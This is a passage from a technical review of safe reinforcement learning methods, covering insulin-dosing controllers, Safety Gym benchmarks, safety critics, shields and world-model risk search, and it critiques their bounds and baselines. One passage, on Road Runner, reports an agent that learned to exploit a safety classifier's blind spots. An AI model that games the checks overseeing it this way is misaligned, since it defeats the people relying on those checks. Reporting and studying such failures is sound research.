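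The scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities of low glucose. If they were accurate probabilities for the next reading, the 457 decisions alone would be followed by at least 114 low readings, or 12% of the total, whereas adults had low glucose 4.2% of the time on average. This patient may have been unusual, but the score more likely measures severity on some other scale.

The controller also had other safeguards. Early in training, a rule-based teacher policy chose the doses, and the controller kept those examples to learn from. Separate fixed rules withheld insulin whenever glucose was clearly low or falling, which prevents many lows without any learned prediction. The paper does not state whether PPO and the other learned controllers had the same rules, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the predictor.

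Liu and colleagues varied several settings, using three random seeds for each. Small changes to the default history window or number of critics made little difference. Raising the risk limit substantially increased the time below 70 mg/dL, which is fairly good evidence that the predicted risk was preventing some lows. But raising the limit would probably have the same effect with a state-only score that switched off insulin above a threshold. They ran no experiments without the classifier, its action input or the fixed insulin rules. Retraining the classifier with every dose set to zero would be an easy way to find out how much the action contributes.

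### Results on robot navigation

The navigation tests come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The safety cost is normally 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost within a limit, which Ray and his co-authors set at 25 per episode of 1000 steps. Liu and colleagues used two tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium*, an updated version by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023).

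Both tasks use a simple robot that turns and moves forwards or backwards. In PointGoal, it earns reward by approaching a target, which moves elsewhere each time the robot reaches it. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation lists eight circular hazards, which incur a cost when the robot enters them, and a vase, which it can hit without incurring a cost. The layout changes every episode. In PointCircle, the robot earns reward by moving fast around a circle, but parts of the circle lie beyond two boundaries, and each step outside them incurs a cost of 1. According to Safety-Gymnasium, a PointCircle episode lasts 500 steps.

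In PointGoal, the risk-gated controller reduced the average cost from 109.9 for PPO to 36.9, while the reward fell from 11.4 to 5.4. In PointCircle, the cost fell from 278.5 to 106.5 and the reward from 25.2 to 10.9. The controller therefore cut the cost by about two thirds but lost more than half of the reward. Its cost still exceeded the budget of 25 in both tasks, and in PointCircle it was outside the boundaries for about a fifth of each episode.

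Two established methods had lower costs. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the expected cost of each policy update. Its variant PCPO first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the limit. Their PointGoal costs were 25.7 and 5.7, but their rewards were slightly negative, so the robots made no progress. The averages and standard deviations match three runs per method, with costs of 0, 0 and 77 for CPO and 0, 0 and 17 for PCPO, so a single bad run accounts for each method's entire cost.

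Liu and colleagues argue for their controller because it had the highest ratio of reward to cost in both tasks, but this ratio ignores the budget. In PointCircle, PPO spent more than half of each episode outside the boundaries and still scored 0.090, close to the risk-gated controller's 0.102. Ray and colleagues recommend ranking every controller that exceeds the budget below every controller that meets it. That rule puts PCPO first in PointGoal, although the robot it controls is useless, and no controller meets the budget in PointCircle.

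A more serious problem is the strength of the baselines. Ji and colleagues had already published results for the same algorithms and tasks. The table gives average reward, then average cost. The 2023 columns show the results from Ji and colleagues, and the 2026 columns show those from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | PointGoal, 2026 | PointGoal, 2023 | PointCircle, 2026 | PointCircle, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
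| Risk-gated | 5.4 / 36.9 | – | 10.9 / 106.5 | – |
| PPO | 11.4 / 109.9 | 26.3 / 48.2 | 25.2 / 278.5 | 54.6 / 202.5 |
| CPO | −0.1 / 25.7 | 20.5 / 27.4 | 4.2 / 61.3 | 92.1 / 43.5 |
| PCPO | −0.7 / 5.7 | 18.8 / 20.5 | 3.1 / 51.7 | 72.8 / 56.5 |

In the 2023 results, CPO earned nearly four times the risk-gated controller's reward in PointGoal, at a lower cost. PCPO stayed within the cost limit and earned more than three times the reward. The gap was even larger in PointCircle. Differences in software version or settings could explain part of this, but even plain PPO did much better in 2023, on both reward and cost. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues trained for fewer steps. They ran everything on a laptop and give no step count for navigation, while Ray and colleagues trained this kind of robot for 10 million steps.

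The newer comparison also appears to contain errors. TRPO-Lag and RCPO are different algorithms, yet they have identical averages and standard deviations in both tasks. In PointGoal, the normalised rewards of most of the established methods imply a PPO reward of about 9.4, but the reported PPO reward is 11.4. The navigation results are therefore weak evidence that risk gating beats well-trained safe reinforcement learning.

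PointGoal also tests partial observation only mildly, because the robot's distance sensor has a range of 3 units and the environment places everything inside a square 3 units wide. A robot near the middle can detect hazards anywhere in the square.

### The error bound

Liu and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error that comes from using a short window and an estimated risk. Let $Q^*$ be the ideal action value, based on the full history and the true risk, and let $\tilde Q$ be the value based on the last $W$ steps and the predicted risk. With $\gamma$ for the discount factor, as before, the largest difference between them satisfies

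$$\max|Q^*-\tilde Q|\;\le\;\frac{L\,C\,\kappa^{W}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{|\lambda-\lambda^*|}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\lambda^*}{1-\gamma}\,O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

The first term comes from discarding old history. It relies on a forgetting assumption, which is that the belief from the last $W$ steps differs from the belief from the full history by at most $C\kappa^W$, with $\kappa$ below 1. The constant $L$ measures how strongly the reward depends on the state. The second term comes from using a risk penalty $\lambda$ that differs from the ideal one, $\lambda^*$. The third is the error in estimating risk from $n$ training examples, and it halves when $n$ quadruples.

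The bound shows what could go wrong, but it is little help in estimating the size of the error in practice. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, $L$ = $C$ = 1, $\kappa$ = 0.9 and the 8-step window, the first term is 0.43 × 10,000, or about 4,300. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no action value can exceed 100, so the bound is larger than any possible error. The window would have to be 88 steps, or 4.4 hours, to bring the first term down to 1.

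The bound also applies to $\tilde Q$, not to the gated value that the controller uses. A second result in the paper, which does concern safety directly, is that with high probability the chosen action's true risk is at most the limit plus the estimation error. That guarantee requires at least one action to pass the limit at every decision. For the patient in the 48-hour analysis, this condition apparently failed nearly half the time.

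### Why more data does not fix a short window

Both results also assume that, as training examples accumulate, the classifier's output approaches the risk given the full history. For a fixed window this is generally false. A classifier whose input is the window $w$ can at best learn

$$P(V=1\mid w,\,a)$$

while the hazard that matters is $P(V=1\mid H_t,a)$. The two agree only if the earlier history adds nothing about the danger.

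Suppose many patients have had a steady reading of 110 mg/dL for the last 24 minutes. Half of them had a sharp rise before that, which makes a recent meal 90% likely. The other half had no rise, which makes a meal 10% likely. In the first example, the risk from 3 units of insulin was 5% with a recent meal and 55% without one. The hazard of that dose is therefore 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10% in the first group and 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 55% = 50% in the second. The classifier receives the same 24-minute window for everyone, so its prediction converges to the average, 30%. A 25% limit then rules out the dose for all of them, including the first group, whose hazard is 10%.

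The error can also allow a dangerous dose. If four patients in five had the earlier rise, the estimate converges to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. This is within the limit, so the dose is allowed, and one patient in five receives a dose with a 50% risk. More data would not correct this, because the estimate would only settle closer to 18%. At 95% confidence, ten thousand independent examples of this window and dose would place it within about 0.75 percentage points of 18%, and a million would place it within about 0.075.

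The paper's own assumption of forgetting allows a repair. If discarding old history changes the belief by at most $C\kappa^W$, it changes the risk by at most the same amount, so the correct statement is

$$|\hat\rho(w,a)-P(V=1\mid H_t,a)|\;\le\;\varepsilon_n+C\kappa^{W}$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the estimation error that shrinks with more data. The third term of the bound then needs an extra $\lambda^*C\kappa^W/(1-\gamma)$, and the safety guarantee needs an extra $C\kappa^W$ on top of the limit. Both additions disappear only as the window grows.

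Liu and colleagues' insulin controller partly avoids the problem because its estimate of active insulin can carry information about doses from before the window. It has no similar summary of earlier meals or glucose rises. A longer window would help separate the two groups of patients, but the classifier would have more inputs and need more examples. A longer window also wouldn't help if the sensor never registered the meal.

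## Safety critics and learning without repeated failures

Predicting the risk of an insulin dose directly requires a long horizon, so each label takes a long time to obtain. A safety critic avoids this wait by learning from single steps, using its own estimate of the risk from the next state in place of the final outcome.

In a state that is not yet a failure, the chance of failing later is the average of the chances in the states the action might lead to. Srinivasan and colleagues express this as a recursive equation. A failure state has a value of 1, and any other state and action have the average value of what follows, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. For each recorded step, training computes this value from the critic's current estimates and moves the estimate for that state and action towards the result.

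### A three-state example

In a simple example, a robot is steady, stumbling or fallen, and it can walk or run. If it walks while steady, it stays steady. If it walks while stumbling, it recovers with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls. If it runs while steady, it stumbles with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays steady. If it runs while stumbling, it is equally likely to recover or fall.

Suppose the robot always walks after its first action, and we leave out the discount for now. Walking while steady has a failure value of 0. Walking while stumbling has a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Running while steady leads to a stumble 20% of the time, so its value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The critic can learn this last value without any record of a robot that ran and later fell. It needs only records of stumbles after running and separate records of falls after stumbling.

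If the robot always runs instead, the values depend on each other. Let $x$ be the value of running while steady and $y$ the value of running while stumbling:

$$x=\gamma(0.8x+0.2y),\qquad y=\gamma(0.5+0.5x)$$

Without a discount, $x$ and $y$ both equal 1, because a robot that never stops running eventually falls. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, $x$ is 0.89 and $y$ is 0.94. The table uses this discount throughout.

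| State and action | Chance of falling at once | Failure value if the robot then walks | Failure value if the robot then runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, walk | 0% | 0 | 0.88 |
| Steady, run | 0% | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Stumbling, walk | 10% | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Stumbling, run | 50% | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The last column is nearly useless for choosing an action. A robot that keeps running will fall whatever it does first, so all four values are close together. A critic can rank actions well only if the policy that takes over afterward is reasonably safe.

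### What the discount does to the number

The robot that always runs is certain to fall, yet its value is 0.89, and it would be 0.41 with $\gamma$ = 0.9. The value is below 1 because a failure $n$ steps away is discounted by $\gamma^n$, which also lowered the score of the car's certain crash. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a certain failure 100 steps away has a value of about 0.37, roughly the same as a 37% chance of failing on the next step. A threshold of 0.4 would allow both. For the same reason, a threshold of 0.1 on the output doesn't limit the risk to 10%.

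Without a discount, the critic estimates the probability of ever failing, but it is harder to train. If each update can be off by 0.001, the errors can add up to $0.001/(1 - \gamma)$, which is 0.1 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and has no limit when $\gamma$ is 1.

Control engineers have another recursion that doesn't fade with distance. It comes from reachability analysis, which works out the states from which a system can still avoid danger. Let $m(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, with negative values for a violation. For a system without randomness, with $s'$ for the next state and $a'$ for the next action,

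$$M(s,a)=\min\left\{m(s),\ \max_{a'}M(s',a')\right\}$$

The minimum keeps the worst margin over the trajectory, and the maximum assumes the safest continuation. For the car 40 m from an obstacle, braking now has a value of +0.9 m, the gap left when it stops. Holding speed for one step has a value of −1.6 m, the distance by which the car overruns. The sign shows whether the crash is still avoidable, however many steps away it is. But the designer has to supply a graded margin, while a safety critic needs only a record of whether each step failed. The margin also isn't a probability, so it can't represent a 30% chance that a dose causes low glucose. Calculating the value exactly requires a model of the system, as do shields computed in advance.

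### Three early critics

Three methods from 2020 use almost the same recursion. They differ in where the critic's training examples of failure come from and in how they handle an action whose predicted risk is too high.

SQRL, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, starts training where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator. The robot practises an easy task there while the critic filters its actions. The robot favours actions that score just under the threshold, since those give the most information about where the boundary lies. The critic learns only from recent episodes of the filtered policy. Older episodes would include random behaviour from the start of training, which would make even cautious actions look dangerous, as in the last column of the table. The robot then learns the real task while the finished critic keeps filtering. If no sampled action passes, the robot takes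 the one with the lowest score.

A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 m/s and then learned to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster speed, a third as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. A simulated hand dropped the cube it was rotating less often with SQRL than with any other method, but the unfiltered policy became better at rotating it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the controller took a long detour when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

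SQRL's safety proof needs four assumptions:

- The critic is exact.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up later.
- Any step that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- Every state that is not yet a failure offers a safe action.

Running faster than in practice makes the coverage assumption less likely to hold. A car traveling at 25 m/s, 37.5 m from its obstacle, violates the last assumption because just before impact it has not yet crashed but has no safe action left.

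Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, let the robot learn during the task itself but make the critic overestimate failure on purpose. They add a term to the training loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q]\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the critic's score. Minimising the term raises the scores of actions that the current policy $\pi$ would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the records. These effects cancel for actions that are equally common in the policy's choices and the records, so the term adds caution mainly for actions that the robot has rarely tried. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much caution the term adds.

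Their guarantee says that, with high probability, the chance of failure after each policy update is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-\Delta\right)$$

The designer chooses $\chi$, the allowed failure rate. The sampling error $\zeta$ shrinks with more data, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. The fraction inside the brackets accounts for the change in policy, where $\delta$ limits the size of each update and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest effect that the new policy's choice of action has on the failure probability in any state. The guarantee also requires each update to solve its constrained optimisation problem.

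With $\gamma$ = 0.99, $\delta$ = 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ = 0.1, that fraction is 1.4 and adds 140 to the bound on a probability, which can't exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate by 1.4 on average to cancel it, even though the scale only runs from 0 to 1. The bound shows why overestimation and small updates help, but it is too loose to certify a real system with settings like these.

The experimental results are more useful. On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Some failures remained even with $\chi$ set to 0, because a new critic starts with no information about the task. The action filter probably contributed in a simpler way than the theory suggests. As Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe the implementation, the filter samples 100 actions and executes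 the one with the lowest score, whether or not any of them passes the threshold, so the threshold never changes the choice.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies. The task policy optimises only for reward. When its proposed action scores above the threshold, a recovery policy, trained to minimise the critic's score, acts instead. Because the critic scores actions as well as states, the recovery policy can replace an action that would lead to an unsafe state. The paper notes that a critic of states alone would be simpler but could not trigger the recovery policy until the robot had reached such a state.

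The task policy still has to learn from steps it didn't control. Thananjeyan and colleagues train it as if its proposed action had been carried out, so it learns that proposing a dangerous move leads to a recovery and little progress. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it achieved 3 times as many, based on three runs per method. Most of the competing methods, including SQRL, used the same pre-trained critic, so the comparison is good evidence that a separate recovery policy helps. It is weaker evidence about how safe the robot was, because the ratio can rise with more successes even if violations don't fall.

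Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. The table gives their results for the version whose recovery policy plans without a learned model. The warning column is computed from the discount $\gamma$ and the threshold, as the largest $n$ for which $\gamma^n$ exceeds the threshold.

| Task | Violating steps in the initial data | Discount | Threshold | Earliest warning of a certain violation | Violations with recovery in control |
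|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1163 of 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 83% |
| Maze from images | 3466 of 20,000 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps | 72% |
| Lifting a block | 363 of 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 95% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 896 of 20,000 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 55% |
| Surgical robot | 649 of 6000 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

In the block-lifting task, the critic raised the alarm before nearly all violations, but the recovery policy failed to prevent them. That policy may have been poor, or the alarm may have come too late, which is plausible because it gave at most 4 steps of warning. A higher discount factor would give earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when it was too high, the critic gave high scores to safe and unsafe states alike. On the surgical robot, the critic missed every violation, so a better recovery policy would not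 have helped.

### A budget instead of a fixed limit

A fixed threshold applies to each action separately, regardless of how much risk the controller has already run. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces it with a risk budget, the expected discounted cost that the controller may still incur. The policy proposes up to two actions, each with a probability and a share of the budget. A backup critic estimates the minimum cost after each action, which is the cost of continuing as safely as possible instead of following the current policy. If the proposal would exceed the budget in expectation, the shield mixes in the safest known action with just enough probability to bring the average within budget. Any part of an action's share above its minimum cost carries over to the next step.

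Suppose a pump has a hazard budget of 10% for the patient at 110 mg/dL, and its policy proposes 3 units of insulin, with a hazard of 30%. The safest dose is 0 units, with a hazard of 1%. The shield would give 0 units 69% of the time and 3 units 31% of the time, since 0.69 × 1% + 0.31 × 30% ≈ 10%. A 10% limit on each dose's hazard would never allow 3 units. Mixing doses can earn more reward while keeping the average within the same budget, which makes sense when the budget limits something like wear on a machine. It seems hard to justify for a patient, because nearly a third of such decisions carry a 30% chance of harm.

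The paper proves that the expected cost exceeds the initial budget by at most $2\Delta_b/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta_b$ is the backup critic's largest error for any state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 200 times the error. An error of 0.05 could then let the expected cost reach 20, twice the budget in most of the experiments. The bound also holds during training, but the critic is least accurate at the start, and nobody can measure its largest error over a continuous range of states.

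ProSh did well on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each. It stayed within the cost limit throughout on two running tasks and, after an initial period, on two circling tasks. On PointGoal, its average cost was below the limit of 5, but it earned less reward than CPO, which exceeded the limit. The risk-gated controller of Liu and colleagues had a cost of 36.9 on the same task, though the training settings probably differed. PPO-Saute was the only method that stayed within the limit on all six tasks, but it made almost no progress on the two tasks with a goal to reach.

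### How blocking an action hides its risk

False alarms can persist in all these filters, as in the risk-gated insulin controller, because a blocked action yields no new evidence. The critic also needs examples of failure to learn from, and it gets fewer of them as it becomes better at preventing failures.

Suppose an insulin pump is learning the risk of low glucose from two doses, which is truly 5% for one and 30% for the other. Once a dose has been used 10 times, the pump blocks it if more than 10% of its uses have led to low glucose. The 5% dose has a 9% chance of causing at least two lows in its first 10 uses. If that happens, the pump never gives the dose again, so its estimated risk stays at 20% or more. The 30% dose has a 15% chance of passing the first check, but the pump then keeps giving it, and the next few lows correct the estimate. After long training, most of the remaining errors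 are therefore false alarms.

The overestimation that Bharadhwaj and colleagues build in can strengthen this loop. It raises the scores of actions missing from the records, which contain only actions the robot carried out. A high score can therefore keep the robot from trying an action and recording the data that would lower the score.

A recursive critic can lower an outdated score without the robot retrying the action, which a classifier with fixed labels cannot do. If the robot in the three-state example begins by always running, the critic scores running while steady at 0.89. The robot later learns to walk after a stumble. The old records still show that running led to a stumble 20% of the time, and the critic can combine them with its new estimate for stumbling to lower the score to 0.02. This works only for actions already in the records, and only if training keeps those records. SQRL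 discards them to avoid pessimism.

A network can also forget rare failures. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured this in the video game Pong, defining a catastrophe as the paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen. A system blocked every attempt and penalised the agent for it. Long after the agent had mastered the game, it still tried the forbidden move about 0.012 times per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 with learning switched off, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing actions at random. The probability its policy assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent apparently had to repeat the mistake to remember the penalty.

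A safety critic is open to the same problem, because violations become a smaller share of its training data as safe steps accumulate. In the block-lifting data of Thananjeyan and colleagues, a random training batch of 1000 steps contains about 18 violations. After another 80,000 safe steps, it would contain fewer than 4. Storing failures separately and giving them the same total weight as safe steps would solve this but distort the scores. If failures are 1% of the data, this weighting turns a true risk of 1% into a score of 50%. Such scores are acceptable for a filter with a tuned threshold, but not as estimates of hazard.

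### Other sources of labels

The most direct remedy is to cause the failures somewhere else. SQRL does this in its practice phase, and critics that train inside a learned world model can do it in imagined steps. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected the 649 violating steps by repeatedly steering the instrument into the nearest obstacle. Skipping this preparation in the block-lifting task made performance much worse, but the method still worked well with 1000 initial steps instead of 20,000. At the same rate, those 1000 steps would include about 18 violations. Such failures do little harm when a robot hits plastic obstacles. For insulin, they would have to come from a simulator, which has errors, or from past patients, whose medical records are confounded.

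A person can also label an action before the agent takes it, so while the person is watching, the system can learn which actions are dangerous without any failures. Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. A classifier then learned to imitate these decisions and took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents had no catastrophes, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 in each game.

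Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, so training rewarded it for exploiting the classifier's mistakes. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, which the classifier failed to recognise as dangerous. Twenty minutes of correcting labels and another round of training reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. A filter that looks reliable on ordinary behaviour can therefore fail once a policy has trained against it for long enough.

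The main cost is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time to label one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the classifier needs. For Pong this was 0.8 s × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoids catastrophes nearly always would have a $\rho$ of about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days. The labels become more expensive as the agent becomes safer. All the catastrophes were also ones that a last-moment correction could prevent, so the person only had to recognise immediate danger. Someone judging an insulin dose would have to predict glucose hours ahead.

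Newer work aims to demand less of the operator's attention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains an intervention agent alongside a robot's policy. The agent decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control, with a human as backup. This reduces the operator's work, but the agent is also a learned model and can misjudge when to intervene.

For failures that always follow from the same action, a table of past mistakes may be enough. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store every catastrophic pair of state and action in a table and forbid it from then on. They tested this on a small grid with some lava tiles, where the reward was 10 for reaching the goal and −1000 for stepping in lava. The agent with the table never repeated a mistake and was the only one to reach the best policy quickly. Several of the other agents learned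 to hardly move. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables.

The method requires one failure for each distinct mistake, which may be acceptable for a fleet of delivery robots but not if each failure is a death. It also assumes discrete states, a short enough list, and feedback that identifies the action at fault. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, a car's crash record shows the impact, but the action that caused it may have been holding speed 26 steps earlier.

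A table works when an action is always safe or always catastrophic, but when outcomes are random, the hazard has to be estimated. In the pump example, giving no insulin has a 1% risk of a low, so a pump that banned a dose after a single low would have a 63% chance of banning even the zero dose within 100 uses. A follow-up paper, *A Rule-based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022), turns remembered mistakes into rules that also block other actions with the same outcome. In a driving problem with several tasks, the rules significantly reduced unsafe outcomes and increased the reward. General rules reduce the number of failures needed for learning, but they can also forbid safe actions that nobody has tried.

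The remaining approach is to start with too much caution and relax it as evidence accumulates. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. The low threshold blocks many safe actions, which reduces reward early on. Raising it lets the agent try actions that were previously blocked, which can correct false alarms, but each increase also allows some dangerous actions.

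Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, start with a critic that can treat every state as unsafe until experience shows otherwise. If such a critic blocked actions, the controller could never move. SCPO instead multiplies the reward for each action by the estimated probability that the whole run stays safe. An action that looks certain to fail earns nothing, but the agent can still take it and find out that it was harmless, so the critic keeps getting new labels. This means that real violations occur during training. A large enough reward can also outweigh the reduction, and in one of the paper's examples the agent still prefers an action with a 50% chance of violating the constraint. Mhamed and Gu therefore consider raising the probability to a higher power. With a power of 5, the 50% action keeps only 3% of its reward, while one that is 99% safe keeps 95%.

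## Predicting hazard by simulating each candidate action in a learned model

A controller can predict what an action would do and then judge the predicted outcome, whereas direct classifiers and safety critics estimate risk directly from an observation and an action. This requires three neural networks. An encoder compresses the camera image into a latent, a much shorter list of numbers. A world model predicts how the latent changes under a given action. A risk classifier then scores the predicted latents for signs of a violation.

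Deng and colleagues use this arrangement in a controller called Risk-Triggered Search. They started from a published robot controller whose policy turns the current image and an image of the goal into a plan. The controller's world model is a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts future latents without generating images. They trained only the risk classifier and left the policy and world model unchanged.

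Let $\hat z_0$ be the latent of the current image and $a_j$ the plan's block $j$, which is five actions long. The world model $F$ predicts each later latent from everything before it:

$$\hat z_{j+1}=F(\hat z_0,\dots,\hat z_j,\;a_0,\dots,a_j)$$

The classifier gives each block a score $R(\hat z_j,a_j)$. If no score exceeds the threshold, the robot starts the plan as proposed. Otherwise the controller searches for a similar plan that passes, and if it finds none, it uses a fallback. All plans start from the same current latent, but their predicted latents differ once their actions differ.

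### Why the classifier learns from predicted latents

Suppose a robot is 2 m from a wall, and its world model underestimates every movement by 10%. A plan to move 2.1 m would cause a collision, but the model predicts a movement of only 1.89 m. A classifier trained on latents of real images would accept the plan, because a robot that has moved 1.89 m has not hit the wall. If the classifier were instead trained on predicted latents, with labels from the real outcomes, it would learn that collisions begin at a predicted 1.8 m and reject the plan.

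Deng and colleagues therefore ran the policy's plans and altered versions of them in a simulator, labeled each plan by whether it caused a violation, and used these labels to train the classifier on the world model's predictions for the same plans. The classifier can correct only consistent errors in the world model. If the model were equally likely to predict 10% too little or 10% too much movement, a predicted 1.9 m could mean a real move of 2.1 m or 1.7 m, and no classifier could distinguish the two. Because the classifier is trained on one version of the world model, it may need retraining when that model changes. On a real robot, collecting the labels would require carrying out dangerous plans.

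### What simulation adds to the action

In the comparison of equally sized risk networks described earlier, Deng and colleagues found that appending the planned actions to the state predicted hazard little better than guessing, while simulating them raised within-state AUROC to 0.791. Simulating the actions improved on appending them by 0.24 on TwoRoom, where the robot moves between two rooms (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.34), and by 0.26 on Reacher, which uses a jointed arm (0.12 to 0.41).

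This is good evidence that a small risk network benefits from a world model when labelled plans are scarce. But the world model had already learned from other data how actions move the robot, while the network with appended actions had to learn this from 2,176 labelled plans. The comparison also covers only two tasks and small classifiers, so it doesn't show that every risk predictor needs a simulator.

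Another result from the same paper suggests that training on more labels can provide much of the benefit of simulation. On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped object, Deng and colleagues trained a risk network with about 551,000 labels for the first block of a plan, and it reached a within-state AUROC of 0.985. By the formula above, the first block's score uses only the current latent, not a predicted one, so this is close to direct prediction. However, predicting hazard only five steps ahead is easier than predicting it further ahead, and the advantage of simulation should grow with the horizon.

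### Choosing a replacement plan

When a plan fails the check, the controller samples 128 variations of it, keeps the best eight and samples the next round around those. After three rounds, it chooses the passing plan closest to the original. If none passes, the controller either does nothing or takes a low-risk candidate, depending on the configuration.

The search looks for the passing plan closest to the original, so if the original passes the check, the controller can skip the search without changing its behaviour. Deng and colleagues compared 1,968 pairs of runs with and without these unnecessary searches. The actions were identical, and skipping the searches saved 18 to 70% of the computing time.

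Choosing the closest safe plan has an awkward consequence, because the smallest safe change to driving straight at a wall is to stop. Suppose the proposed action has speed $v$ towards the wall, and the alternative is to move sideways along it at speed $w$. The two directions are perpendicular, so the squared distance between the actions is

$$v^2+w^2$$

This is smallest at $w=0$. The robot stops, its policy proposes the same action again, and it can remain stuck. Deng and colleagues therefore add the squared change in speed:

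$$v^2+w^2+(w-v)^2 = 2\left(w-\tfrac{v}{2}\right)^2+\tfrac{3}{2}v^2$$

With the added term, stopping has a penalty of $2v^2$, while moving sideways at half the proposed speed has the minimum penalty, $1.5v^2$. The term matters most in a head-on approach. At 45 degrees, sliding along the wall at 71% of the proposed speed already minimises the original distance measure.

The term helped mainly on PointMaze, a set of mazes not used in training. Using it for the final choice reduced unnecessary stops from 2.1 to 0.7 per run and raised the safe arrival rate, the share of runs that reach the goal without a violation, from 72.1% to 75.8%. Violations also rose, from 7.6% to 9.1%, perhaps because moving along a wall is riskier than standing still. On TwoRoom and Reacher, the change made almost no difference to safe arrivals.

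### Results when the robot acts on the score

The table gives the safe arrival rate, then the violation rate, for all five tasks. In Cube, a robot arm moves a block. The last column shows the competing method with the most safe arrivals.

| Task | Original policy | Risk-Triggered Search | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 75.5% / 21.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% | Risk-aware fine-tuning: 76.7% / 21.3% |
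| Reacher | 8.5% / 84.5% | 50.2% / 37.8% | Recovery-MPC: 50.5% / 22.0% |
| PointMaze | 50.0% / 50.0% | 77.3% / 8.6% | Recovery-MPC: 58.1% / 3.1% |
| Cube | 97.5% / 2.3% | 97.9% / 1.1% | Risk-aware fine-tuning: 99.0% / 0.6% |
| PushT | 75.6% / 16.5% | 75.7% / 15.4% | Guarded A: 77.9% / 15.2% |

The gains on TwoRoom and PointMaze are large. On Reacher, safe arrivals rose nearly sixfold, but more than a third of runs still had a violation. Recovery-MPC uses the same risk scores and, after an alarm, picks the plan with the lowest total risk, however different it is from the original. On Reacher, it matched the safe arrival rate with far fewer violations, so staying close to the original plan seems to have been a poor choice for safety on that task.

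A limit on searches may also have contributed to the violations on Reacher. On both TwoRoom and Reacher, the controller could search only four times per run, after which it followed the original policy without checks. The limit never applied on TwoRoom, where a run has at most four decisions, but a Reacher run can have 14. However, the violation rate on Reacher was still 31.8% in a version with unlimited searches and longer gaps between decisions.

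The safe arrival rate can even rise with less checking. In a separate PointMaze test, limiting searches to half of all decisions raised safe arrivals from 75.8 to 83.9%, because the agent took fewer detours and ran out of time less often. But violations also rose, from 9.1 to 15.9%, so more searching is better if avoiding collisions matters more than finishing the maze.

Simulation added little on the two object-handling tasks, Cube and PushT. Risk-aware fine-tuning, which retrains the policy with the risk score as a penalty, did better on Cube. The block started at its goal in 388 of the 997 Cube tasks, which left little room for improvement. Guarded A did better on PushT. It searches for plans that end near the goal and ignores risk.

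Good within-state ranking was not enough on its own. PushT had the best ranking of the five tasks, but a threshold that rejected none of the policy's safe plans caught only 3.5% of hazardous candidates. Another caught 96.5%, but the search then often found no plan that passed, and safe arrivals fell slightly. On Cube, long plans caused a different problem. In one run, the original plan would have reached the goal safely in four steps, but the controller rejected it because its later, unnecessary steps drifted out of bounds, and the robot never reached the goal.

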